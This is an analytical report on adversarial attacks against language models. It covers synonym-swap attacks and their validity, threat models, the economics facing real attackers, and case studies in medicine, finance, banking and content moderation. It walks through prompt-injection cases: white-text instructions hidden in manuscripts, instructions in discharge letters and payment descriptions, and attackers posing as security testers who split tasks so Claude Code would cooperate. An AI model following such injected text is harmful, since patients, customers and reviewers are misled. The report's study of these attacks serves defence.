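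Attack success rates fell even without safeguards, which suggests that the models themselves have become more robust. The falling rates don't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because each new model differs from the last in many other ways. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with attacked inputs and once without, as Tamber and colleagues did with much smaller models.

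## Whether laboratory attacks resemble real ones

A laboratory attack can be unrealistic in two ways. The alteration may change the correct answer as well as the model's answer, in which case the text is not a valid adversarial example, and counting it as one makes the model look worse than it is. Or the text may be valid, but no spammer or fraudster would bother to produce it, so the attack exaggerates the risk to the model's users.

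### When a synonym changes the correct answer

One film review says that the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and BERT labelled it positive. TextFooler, an attack program, changed the ending to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT switched to negative. The program counted this as a success, but it can't check whether an edit changes the correct label. Most readers would take "baffling" and "sappy" as criticism, so BERT was probably right both times.

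Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) gave this example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and tested how common the problem is. They studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which evolves combinations of synonyms over many generations. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

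The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It uses the same search, but each replacement word must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, each altered sentence must score at least 0.98 for similarity to the original sentence, and the grammar checker must find no new errors. People rated how well the resulting texts preserved the original meaning at about 4. The attack success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short movie reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. The limit on word similarity reduced the success rate most. Without it, the strict attack succeeded on 52.9% of the short reviews.

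Loose rules can also make one attack look better than another. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues ran both attacks' search methods on short reviews under TextFooler's rules, GeneticAttack's succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%, though GeneticAttack's needed over 40 times as many queries.

A change in meaning doesn't always change the correct label. If "the food was cheap and tasty" becomes "the food was fresh and tasty", the meaning is different but the review is still positive. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from changes in meaning that nearly all of TextFooler's successes are invalid. To find out how many of the altered texts have a different correct label, researchers have to ask people to label them.

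### What readers make of the altered texts

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to judge original and altered texts. The altered texts came from nine attacks that replace words, each run with its developers' default settings to fool a smaller relative of BERT on film and Yelp reviews. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled each text positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.

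They then had to pick out the changed words in four more altered texts, this time knowing how many words had been changed. Finally, they compared those texts with the originals. The table shows how often people gave the label recorded in the dataset and how often they suspected a computer.

| Attack | Gave the recorded label (%) | Suspected alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 |
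| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| All altered texts | 71.9 | 60.3 |
| Original texts | 88.8 | 21.4 |

People gave the "wrong" label to 28% of the altered texts, but also to 11% of the originals, presumably because some reviews are ambiguous. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. The increase was concentrated in five of the nine attacks. For the other four, including TextFooler, it was not statistically significant.

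With only two labels to choose from, 55.4% is barely better than guessing. BAE and CLARE both take their replacements from a masked language model, which can suggest words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. For example, both "good" and "terrible" fit in "a ___ film". The freedom to change the meaning may also be why people suspected BAE's texts less often than most, since it lets an attack choose natural words where it might otherwise have to use a rare or awkward synonym.

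If TextFooler succeeds on 86.6% of short reviews, and people keep the original label for 85.9% of its texts, then about 74% of the reviews have an adversarial version that is valid in the narrow sense, compared with 10.6% under the strict rules. This estimate is rough because the two studies attacked different models, and Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately showed people similar numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts. Still, the strict rules evidently reject many texts that would be fair tests of a sentiment classifier. They suit tasks where the whole meaning matters, such as translation.

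The type of alteration matters too. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) used mistakes like those people make when writing. Two of its authors labelled 200 attacked texts, and their labels matched the ones they had given the originals about 88% of the time. This is weaker evidence than a survey of strangers because they were judging their own attack.

Dyrmishi and colleagues may overstate their findings when they conclude that existing text attacks are impractical wherever people read the result. Their participants knew that a computer had altered some of the texts and were looking for signs of it, unlike someone skimming an inbox. Even so, they found only 45% of the changed words in the texts they suspected. The study also covered only English reviews of up to 50 words.

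The study gives a good reason not to rely on automatic quality checks. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, but people who compared them with the originals said that 40.6% contained new errors. The only evidence that the strict version of TextFooler adds no grammatical errors comes from a grammar checker.

### What a spammer needs

A valid text may still be useless to an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues say that a threat model for security research should be well defined and clearly stated, with goals taken from real systems. The attacker should have meaningful limits but still be able to do damage, and there should be no practical attack or defence that always wins. They suggest describing the attacker by answering these questions:

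- What are the attacker's goal and knowledge, and how often can they query the system?
- What inputs can they supply? The strictest case is a change to a given text that nobody can detect. Less strict versions require only that the content survives, that the input looks genuine, or that it carries a certain message. In the loosest case, anything is allowed.
- Who moves first, and can the other side respond?

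Spammers want the filter to accept an advertisement and the recipient to understand it. Spammers usually can't see the filter's parameters, but they can open an account and send themselves test messages. They can write anything that carries the advertisement. The filter's developer can collect the spam that got through and retrain the filter, and then the spammers try something else.

The limit d(x, x′) ≤ ε has no purpose here, because the spammer isn't starting from a text that someone else chose and no reader will compare the message with an earlier draft. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and they couldn't find a convincing one. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but the attack can go ahead without it.

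A spammer may not need to alter a message to get it past a filter. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends ordinary inputs until the system makes a mistake. If a filter misses 1% of spam, a spammer who sends 1,000 different advertisements will get about ten through. A defence against synonym swaps that raises the filter's miss rate on ordinary spam to 2% would double that number, so it could make the filter less secure against the spammers it actually faces.

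Chen and colleagues redesigned the evaluation of text attacks around goals like a spammer's. They replaced general-purpose test data with Advbench, a collection of datasets for security tasks such as detecting spam and abusive messages. They judged attacks mainly by whether the text got through and still delivered its message. The simple tricks they had copied from real users were more practical than the academic attacks, both with and without defences.

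Their scoring favours the kind of attack they built, which isn't a flaw if the criteria are the right ones for spam. But the ranking applies only to attackers whose goals match those criteria. An attacker who needs a human reviewer to miss the alteration would rank the same attacks differently.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack machine learning systems use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradients.

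They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

That sample consists of pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would not include a page crafted well enough to make the detector confidently wrong. When Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

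Their explanation is largely economic. As an invented example, suppose a spammer sends a million messages and earns a tenth of a cent for each one that arrives. Misspelling a few words gets 5% of them through, and a specialist could design an attack that gets 50% through. The extra 450,000 messages would bring in only $450, so paying the specialist $5,000 would make no sense. The argument is weakest when one success is worth a lot, because someone trying to obtain a single payment of $1 million might pay the specialist.

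Researchers seldom measure these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Most attack papers counted queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

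Researchers also often study a model in isolation, although it is usually one component of a larger system, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detection has several layers. The first layers block large-scale activity, including attacks that send many queries, and relatively few events reach the deep learning models in the last layer. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message worked. TextFooler would be hard to use against this system because it sends many queries and needs confidence scores.

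*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for programs that detect intruders in computer networks. It says that outsiders can't obtain the gradients of such a program and aren't meant to query it. Citing Apruzzese and colleagues, it adds that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade one.

However, an attacker can find the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. This is the same kind of search as a gradient attack, but less efficient. It requires many attempts, so it suits someone with a private copy of the detector better than someone who has to send every attempt to a company's server.

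### Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Some cases listed as "real-world" attacks show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases, mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE. In some, a successful attack would not have given a real attacker what they wanted. In others, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to.

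Two cases from 2025 do involve people pursuing their own aims. In July, readers discovered that some research manuscripts contained hidden instructions for AI systems. Zhicheng Lin's commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts. Their writers had used methods such as white text on a white page to tell any AI reviewer to judge the paper favourably. This is indirect prompt injection, and it works only if a reviewer gives the manuscript to a language model.

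One author defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects that defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. A trap could have asked for a harmless code word instead of a good review. The manuscripts show that people attempted the attack, but not that anyone received a better review because of it.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a real attack. The company says it detected the campaign in mid-September and is highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. To get the model to cooperate, the attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security company that was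 testing defences, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. This account comes from Anthropic, which could see the attackers' conversations with the model but also has an interest in how people judge its response.

In both cases, the attackers wrote ordinary sentences that someone with no training in machine learning could have written. As far as these accounts show, they didn't use gradients or a program that tried one synonym after another. This fits the view of Apruzzese and colleagues, even though the espionage group presumably had the money and skill for something more elaborate.

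The manuscripts are a partial exception to the claim that attackers have little reason to hide their changes. The inserted text had to stay invisible, because an editor or reviewer who noticed it might reject the paper. Someone who buys from a spammer or watches a pirated boxing match doesn't mind an obvious alteration, but a reviewer is among the people the author wants to deceive. Hiding an attack therefore matters when a person who would object reads the same text as the model. Even then, the authors hid their text through formatting, which is much easier than searching for words that look innocent.

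Two cases can't show how common such attacks are, and crude attacks are more likely to be recorded because they are easier to recognise. Anyone can search a document for white text, but a carefully reworded message that gets past a filter may look like an ordinary error. The absence of sophisticated attacks from incident reports suggests that they are rare, but the evidence would be stronger if investigators could reliably recognise them.

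### What unrealistic attacks are good for

A common defence of laboratory attacks is that they test the worst case. If a model withstands an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited queries, it should also withstand a spammer who has neither. In symbols, let R be the set of inputs that real attackers can produce and W the set that the laboratory attacker may use. If R lies entirely within W, then

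max over R of the model's loss ≤ max over W of the model's loss

and a model that is safe on W is also safe on R.

The reasoning is sound, but R usually doesn't lie within W. A spammer who knows nothing about the model may write a whole new message, which a laboratory attacker who knows everything about it may not do if the rules allow only synonym swaps. Gilmer and colleagues show this with a model that recognises handwritten digits. At the time, nobody had broken its defence under the usual rule, which limits how much each pixel may change. When the researchers allowed any change to the background but kept the digit readable, the attack succeeded every time. Drawing a line at random across the image also worked, typically after six attempts.

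The inequality also works in only one direction. A model that fails on W may still be safe on R, because the failure might need a change that no real attacker would make. Text models nearly always fail under a long enough search, so a worst-case test rarely gives the reassurance that passing it would provide.

Worst-case tests are useful for checking a developer's claims. If a developer says that no synonym swap can fool a classifier, one valid counterexample disproves the claim, whether or not a criminal would use that swap. These tests are also close to real conditions when attackers can download the model.

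Research into what a model has learned doesn't need realistic attackers. A real attacker is unlikely to use the word "nobody" against a sentence-comparison model, but the word still exposed a flaw in the SNLI dataset. This research does need valid examples. Researchers who counted the "sappy motorbike" review among BERT's errors would be looking for the cause of a mistake that BERT hadn't made.

The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial examples used for training need to be realistic. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* considers texts with obvious errors acceptable only for making a model more robust. But when Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to BERT's training data, its accuracy on normal reviews fell slightly and its robustness didn't change significantly. The strict version of TextFooler produced only 825 examples, which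 improved accuracy slightly but didn't make BERT more robust. An earlier study led by Dyrmishi, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), compared text classification with two kinds of malware-related detection. Training on unrealistic examples sometimes protected a model as well as training on realistic ones, but sometimes helped only a little.

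A test has to copy real attackers' conditions to estimate how often they would succeed. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) did this for systems that look up evidence and judge whether a claim is true. The attacker could make only ten queries per claim and learned only whether the system had answered "true" or "false". A language model rewrote each claim as a whole, and automated checks tested whether the new version still made the same assertion.

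The rewriting fooled modern systems on 20% to 40% of claims. Attacks that change individual words or characters, including TextFooler, fooled them on at most 3.9%. The comparison is uneven because those attacks need confidence scores that the systems don't provide, so the researchers had to develop them on substitute models and then transfer them. But a real attacker would face the same obstacle. The rewriting attack requires no gradients and little patience from the attacker, so if language models make it cheap enough, the economic argument against sophisticated attacks will no longer apply to it.

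## What attacks could do in medicine, finance and content moderation

An attack that fools a model 40% of the time doesn't harm 40% of the people who use it. Someone has to carry out the attack on a system in use, and someone else has to act on the wrong output before anyone notices the mistake. If people use a system n times a year, a rough estimate of the yearly harm is

n × P(attack) × P(wrong output | attack) × P(someone acts on it | wrong output) × average damage

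Most studies measure only the second probability. As an invented example, suppose people consult a medical chatbot 100 million times a year, an attacker reaches one consultation in 100,000, and the attack succeeds 94% of the time. About 940 people then get dangerous advice. If half follow it and a tenth of those are injured, there are 47 injuries. If doctors and pharmacists stop 99% of the dangerous advice, the expected number of injuries drops below one, even though the attack still succeeds 94% of the time.

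### Medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether prompt injection could make commercial chat models recommend unsafe treatments. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment, and then asks whether the treatment is safe. In half of the dialogues, a program added an instruction to one of the patient's messages.

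Each scenario ran three times with the attack and three times without it on three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), for a total of 216 dialogues. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 dialogues with an attack (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without one. The unsafe advice remained in 75 of the attacked dialogues after the patient had asked about safety.

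The 94.4% success rate covers very different kinds of advice. At one extreme, the attacker tried to make the models recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times, while the other two models always recommended it. But in five of the 12 scenarios the attacker promoted red ginseng, and all 45 of those attacks succeeded. Without them, the success rate is 57 of 63, or about 90%.

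The paper also reports a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the most dangerous scenarios. But it lists five such scenarios, which would make 45 dialogues, so it seems to have swapped this figure with the 93.3% (42 of 45) for the next category down. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tested the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, since a model that recommends the drug 60% of the time would do so in all five runs about 8% of the time.

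This second test assumed that the attacker's code was running in the patient's browser, for example in an extension, and changed the message before it reached the model. That is a strong assumption. Someone with that much control could probably also change the reply on the patient's screen, without having to fool the model. An attack through a document that the model reads requires much less access.

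The study involved no real patients, and no clinician supervised the models. All six models have successors. Newer models have generally resisted prompt injection better in their developers' own tests, but those tests mostly cover coding, web browsing and computer use.

A ginseng seller has an obvious motive for such an attack. It's harder to see who would profit from recommending thalidomide to a pregnant woman, so that attacker would probably want to hurt people. The woman also couldn't normally get thalidomide without a doctor and a pharmacist, whereas anyone can buy ginseng. Ginseng is less poisonous, but a patient with rectal bleeding who takes it instead of seeing a doctor could still come to serious harm.

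A doctor who reads the model's output may not notice the attack either. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in hospital discharge letters and medical images, then gave them to Gemma 3, a model that anyone can download. Some of the instructions were meant to make it leave out a diagnosis. In one case, the normal summary named a kidney cancer, while the attacked summary offered only general reassurance. Two physicians checked a sample of 234 answers and flagged almost none of those from this omission attack.

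A doctor who also read the original letter could see that the summary left out the cancer, but people ask for a summary to avoid reading the whole letter.

Other instructions promoted nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, which would benefit a company that sells it. Without an attack, Gemma 3 never recommended the drug. With one, it recommended the drug for either 35 or all 50 of the letters, depending on how the researchers delivered the instruction. In the version that worked for 35 letters, 30 of the 50 answers cited a prescribing note from the institution, which a careful reader could check.

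Hauke and colleagues propose translating the model's internal activity into words and having a second model look for signs of manipulation. For the letters, this caught at least 90% of the attacks that hid a diagnosis, but only 14% of the most effective attacks that promoted the drug. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial model may not have.

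A successful attack isn't always dangerous. *MPIB* (2026), a collection of medical prompt-injection tests, measures the likely harm to the patient as well as whether the attack worked. According to Hauke and colleagues, its results show that attack success and likely harm can differ considerably. For example, a model might obey an instruction to mention a product and still tell the patient to go to hospital.

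Models can give dangerous advice without being attacked. Hauke and colleagues cite an evaluation of 31 models on 100 real cases that family doctors had referred to specialists, in which up to 22% of cases had the potential for severe harm. Models also repeat other people's mistakes. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which researchers put one made-up disease, symptom or test into each of a set of fictional cases. The chatbots often accepted the invented detail and explained it confidently. A one-line warning in the prompt made this much less common, so such safeguards are worth having even if nobody attacks the system.

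If a model has access to patient records, an attack can also expose private information. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes a hypothetical user who gets a poorly secured hospital system to list every patient with HIV. The simplest protection is to let the model read only the records that the person asking is allowed to see, so that fooling it won't reveal any others.

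### Medical billing

Some possible attackers already write the text that the system reads. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) argues that the American payment system gives doctors and hospitals a reason to manipulate insurers' software. Doctors and hospitals send insurers codes for each patient's diagnoses and treatments, and software helps decide whether the insurer pays. Some providers "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than they provided.

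Providers can also influence the decision without lying. Finlayson and colleagues report that the website of the Endocrine Society, an organisation for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It told them to bill instead for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, which are accurate codes because the patient has those diseases.

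An attack could also work by swapping ordinary words. In one of their hypothetical examples, a doctor writes "lumbago" instead of "back pain" and "alcohol dependence" instead of "alcohol abuse", and a program then rates the patient's risk of opioid abuse as low instead of high.

Someone in a billing department has two advantages over the spammer from the earlier example. They send claims as part of the job, and the insurer's responses show them which wording works. Better wording can also earn the hospital enough to justify paying a specialist to find it. If a hospital submits 100,000 claims a year and better wording earns it an extra $20 on 5% of them, it gains $100,000 a year, far more than a specialist's fee of $5,000.

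Audits and the threat of prosecution discourage open fraud, but they work less well against statements that are true. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image or record when it is created, so that investigators can tell whether someone changed it later. That would expose an altered image, but it wouldn't help when the doctor chose the wording while writing the original note.

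The main damage is financial, though a false diagnosis can also stay in a patient's record and mislead the next doctor. A flaw in hospital software may last a long time. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) notes that most American hospitals in 2013 were still using a set of diagnosis codes from 1978, although a newer set had come out in 1990.

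The argument about motive is convincing because billing fraud is already common. The evidence that machine-made text attacks would work on insurers' software is much weaker. The attacks in the 2018 paper fooled three medical classifiers, but all three worked on images: eye photographs, chest X-rays and mole photographs.

### Stock predictions

Some trading models read social media to predict whether a share price will rise or fall. An attacker can't edit other people's posts, but can quote them with small changes. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested this attack on three models, using tweets about 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016.

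One real tweet said that the mining company BHP would split off some assets, with details "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The attacker's quote tweet changed "filled" to "exercised". Adding it to the other tweets the model read changed the prediction from up to down.

With one quote tweet and one replaced word, the attack reversed between 11.8% and 19.7% of the models' correct predictions. Replacing a word at random reversed between 4.5% and 11.9%. Changing more tweets or words made the attack only slightly more effective.

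These rates look low next to TextFooler's, but even a small drop in accuracy matters in stock prediction. Xie and colleagues say the best models are right about 60% of the time, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time. One version of the attack reversed 16.8% of the correct predictions made by the model Stocknet. The same rate would reduce a model's accuracy from 60% to 49.9%, making it useless for trading.

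The researchers also simulated an investor who starts with $10,000 and follows Stocknet's predictions for about two years. The investor ended with up to $3,200 less when the model was attacked than when it was not.

This attack would be harder in practice because it uses gradients, which require access to the model's parameters, and a trading firm has good reason to keep those secret. The quote tweet would also have to pass whatever filter the firm uses to select posts. Finally, the simulated investor trades on the model's prediction alone, while a real fund could compare it with other information or limit its bet on any one prediction.

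An attacker who makes the investor lose money profits only by trading too, for instance by betting that a share will fall and then causing enough automated selling to push its price down. One investor with $10,000 can't move the price of a large mining company, so the attack would have to fool a big fund or many investors who use similar models.

Xie and colleagues mention a 2013 case in which text moved the market. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the stock market lost $136 billion in value within about a minute. The researchers acknowledge that this wasn't an adversarial attack. The false news came from a trusted account, so a person could reasonably have believed it too. An attacker who can post false news from a trusted account has little need to find the one word that fools a model.

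### Banking assistants

A bank's chat assistant can read text from strangers, because anyone who sends a customer money can write a description of the payment. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of this weakness at Bunq, a Dutch online bank. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, the security company that did the test, and the article advertises the company's services.

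In the demonstration, the tester sent a customer €0.02 with an instruction hidden in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again. This kind of phishing is more convincing than an email from a stranger because the request appears in the bank's own app and can mention the customer's real payments.

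Bunq already had filters against prompt injection. According to Vissers and Van hamme, the filters caught a crude version of the attack but missed a more careful one that looked like ordinary payment information. The company says it then helped Bunq fix the flaw and confirmed that the fix worked.

The article doesn't say how many attempts the attack needed or whether the testers used the live app or a copy. It also doesn't mention any customer who lost money. To lose money, a customer would have to ask a question that makes the assistant read the payment description, and then believe the message and enter a password or other secret. The bank could still stop a suspicious transfer after that.

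Some of the suggested fixes would help even if the model remained easy to fool. If the assistant can't show links to outside websites, it can't send customers to a fake login page. If it doesn't need the payment description to answer a question, the bank can leave the description out. But if the assistant can make payments itself, the attacker doesn't have to persuade the customer.

### Hate speech and misinformation

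People who post abuse or false rumours control every word of the post and can usually see whether the platform accepts it. A detector helps the platform decide whether to publish the post, block it, or send it to a human moderator. If the detector misses it, other users can still report it, but some people will have read it by then, and a threat against one person does its damage once that person reads it.

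A rewritten threat can be obvious to a person and still get past an automated detector. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier research in which a detector classified "I want to kill you" as hateful but missed "I would love to send you to heaven today".

In a review of earlier attacks on content moderation, the results vary so much that a single success rate would mean very little. Replacing letters with lookalikes and adding invisible characters reduced one hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Texts rewritten by a language model fooled another hate-speech detector 90.7% of the time, but a different rewriting method fooled a misinformation detector only 15.7% of the time.

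Chai and colleagues' defence relies on the attacker having to keep the message's meaning. When a post arrives, a language model paraphrases it several times. The detector scores the original and all the paraphrases for harmfulness, and the system averages the scores. For example, if an altered post scores 0.2 and four paraphrases score 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the post, which the detector would have accepted on its original score.

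They tested the defence on tweets about news events. Journalists had labelled the tweets as rumours or not. The table shows attack success rates in percent. DeepWordBug makes typos, and TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler. TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, while ExplainDrive finds the most influential parts and alters them in several ways.

| Detector | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
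|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| BERT with rewriting | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| Five detectors with rewriting | 12.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Rewriting helped far more than adversarial training, and it helped against all four attacks. Chai and colleagues also trained a more elaborate version on examples from the first three attacks and tested it against ExplainDrive, which wasn't in its training data. ExplainDrive succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% against the best competing method.

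They also offer a mathematical argument for using many rewrites. Let δ be the distance between the detector's average score for texts with this meaning and the threshold, σ² the variance of the scores, and N the number of rewrites. If the average is on the correct side of the threshold, then

P(correct decision) ≥ 1 − σ² / [ (N + 1) δ² ]

With σ² = 0.04 and δ = 0.2, four rewrites guarantee at least 80% and nine guarantee at least 90%.

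The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it treats the scores as independent. The same detector scores every version, so if it doesn't recognise a new insult, it may give the wrong score to every rewrite that contains it. The attacker also chose the original post because it scores low, so it isn't a random example of the ways to express its meaning.

None of the four attacks was designed to beat the rewriting step, so an attack adapted to it might succeed more often. The defence is also expensive, because a platform using five detectors and four rewrites would have to generate the rewrites and compute 25 scores for every post. It could save money by running the full system only on posts that the ordinary detector classifies with low confidence, but a successful attack may produce a wrong classification with high confidence, and that post would then skip the full system.

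### Legitimate reasons to evade a classifier

Some people have good reasons to get past a classifier. A government can look for political criticism with the same kind of software that a platform uses to find hate speech. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" for 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because censors block the real date. This works like a spammer's trick, since readers understand the message but a simple filter doesn't detect it. People could also use coded language to discuss a trade union or a religious meeting when an employer or the police may be scanning their messages.

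A better defence can also do harm. A language model that knows what "May 35th" means could rewrite it as "4 June 1989", and Chai and colleagues' method would then help a censor find posts that use the phrase. Anyone weighing the harm that a published attack could do should also consider whom the attack would protect and who would use the defence.

Finlayson and colleagues describe a harder case. An insurer uses a model to reject opioid prescriptions because doctors have overprescribed them. A doctor is certain that one patient badly needs an opioid but expects the model to reject the prescription, so she adds phrases to the record that she knows will get it approved.

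The doctor may be right, since she has examined the patient and the model hasn't. But the same phrases would work for a doctor who sells prescriptions, and an honest doctor can also be wrong about a patient. Her use of them is easier to justify if everything she writes is true and she can't quickly appeal to a person. A censored writer usually can't appeal either, and a political post doesn't put a patient at risk of addiction.

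### How much evidence there is of actual harm

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Under controlled conditions, Lee, Hauke, Xie, Chai and their colleagues all caused models to produce wrong outputs, across many models and several kinds of text. Their results make it very likely that a capable attacker with the right access could fool similar systems, but they provide much less evidence about the consequences. Only Xie and colleagues estimated a loss, and they had to assume an investor who always follows the model.

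There is less evidence of flaws in live products, and its quality varies. It is strongest for content moderation, where Yang and colleagues tested commercial services among other systems. The evidence for banking is the Bunq case, which rests on one company's account and may not have involved the live app. Lee and colleagues used commercial models in medical consultations they built themselves, so they didn't find a flaw in a service that patients use.

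Evidence of harm to people is the weakest. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had found an advanced adversarial attack in health care, but that was before chat models came into wide use. They put medical fraud at $250 billion, which covers every kind of fraud, including claims for treatment that never took place. The figure shows people have a strong motive to deceive insurers, but it doesn't measure damage from adversarial text. The market fall of 2013 was real, but a stolen account and a false report caused it. The espionage campaign Anthropic described is better evidence that attackers misuse language models, though its known victims were organisations and it didn't involve misleading patients or bank customers.

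Harm of this kind could also be hard to recognise. If a hidden instruction makes a model leave out a diagnosis and the patient gets worse, the hospital may record it as an ordinary mistake. To find the real cause, investigators would have to suspect tampering and obtain the exact text the model received.

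## Whether publishing an attack helps defenders or attackers more

Publishing an attack can give more people the means to use it, but it can also help defenders stop it. Which effect is larger depends on several factors that Shevlane and Dafoe set out. Two of them concern attackers:

- Counterfactual possession: would attackers have got the knowledge without the publication, for instance by discovering it themselves?
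- Capacity to apply it: can people who read about the method make it work?

The other three concern defenders:

- Resources for finding a solution: how many more people will work on a defence because of the publication?
- Availability of a solution: does an effective fix exist at all?
- Cost of spreading it: how hard is it to get the fix to everyone who needs it?

Publishing an attack helps only those attackers who couldn't have found the method themselves but are skilled enough to use it after reading about it. An expert criminal group may already know the method, and a novice may not understand the paper.

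### A break-even calculation

Suppose sixty attackers know about a flaw in a language model, and another twenty would learn of it if it were published. Each attacker does one unit of harm. Nobody will fix the flaw unless someone discloses it, and the resulting fix prevents a share c of the harm.

If the researcher stays silent, the harm is 60. If the researcher publishes, it is 80(1 − c). Publication therefore reduces harm only if

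80(1 − c) < 60, which means c > 25%

The researcher could instead tell only the model's developer. If the developer then fixes the flaw equally well, the harm is 60(1 − c), because the twenty newcomers never learn of the flaw.

| Share of harm the fix prevents | Silence | Publication | Private notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 25% | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 75% | 60 | 20 | 15 |

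Notifying the developer privately does better than publishing in every row. The case for also publishing therefore depends on the claims that the developer won't produce as good a fix without public pressure and that other defenders need the information too.

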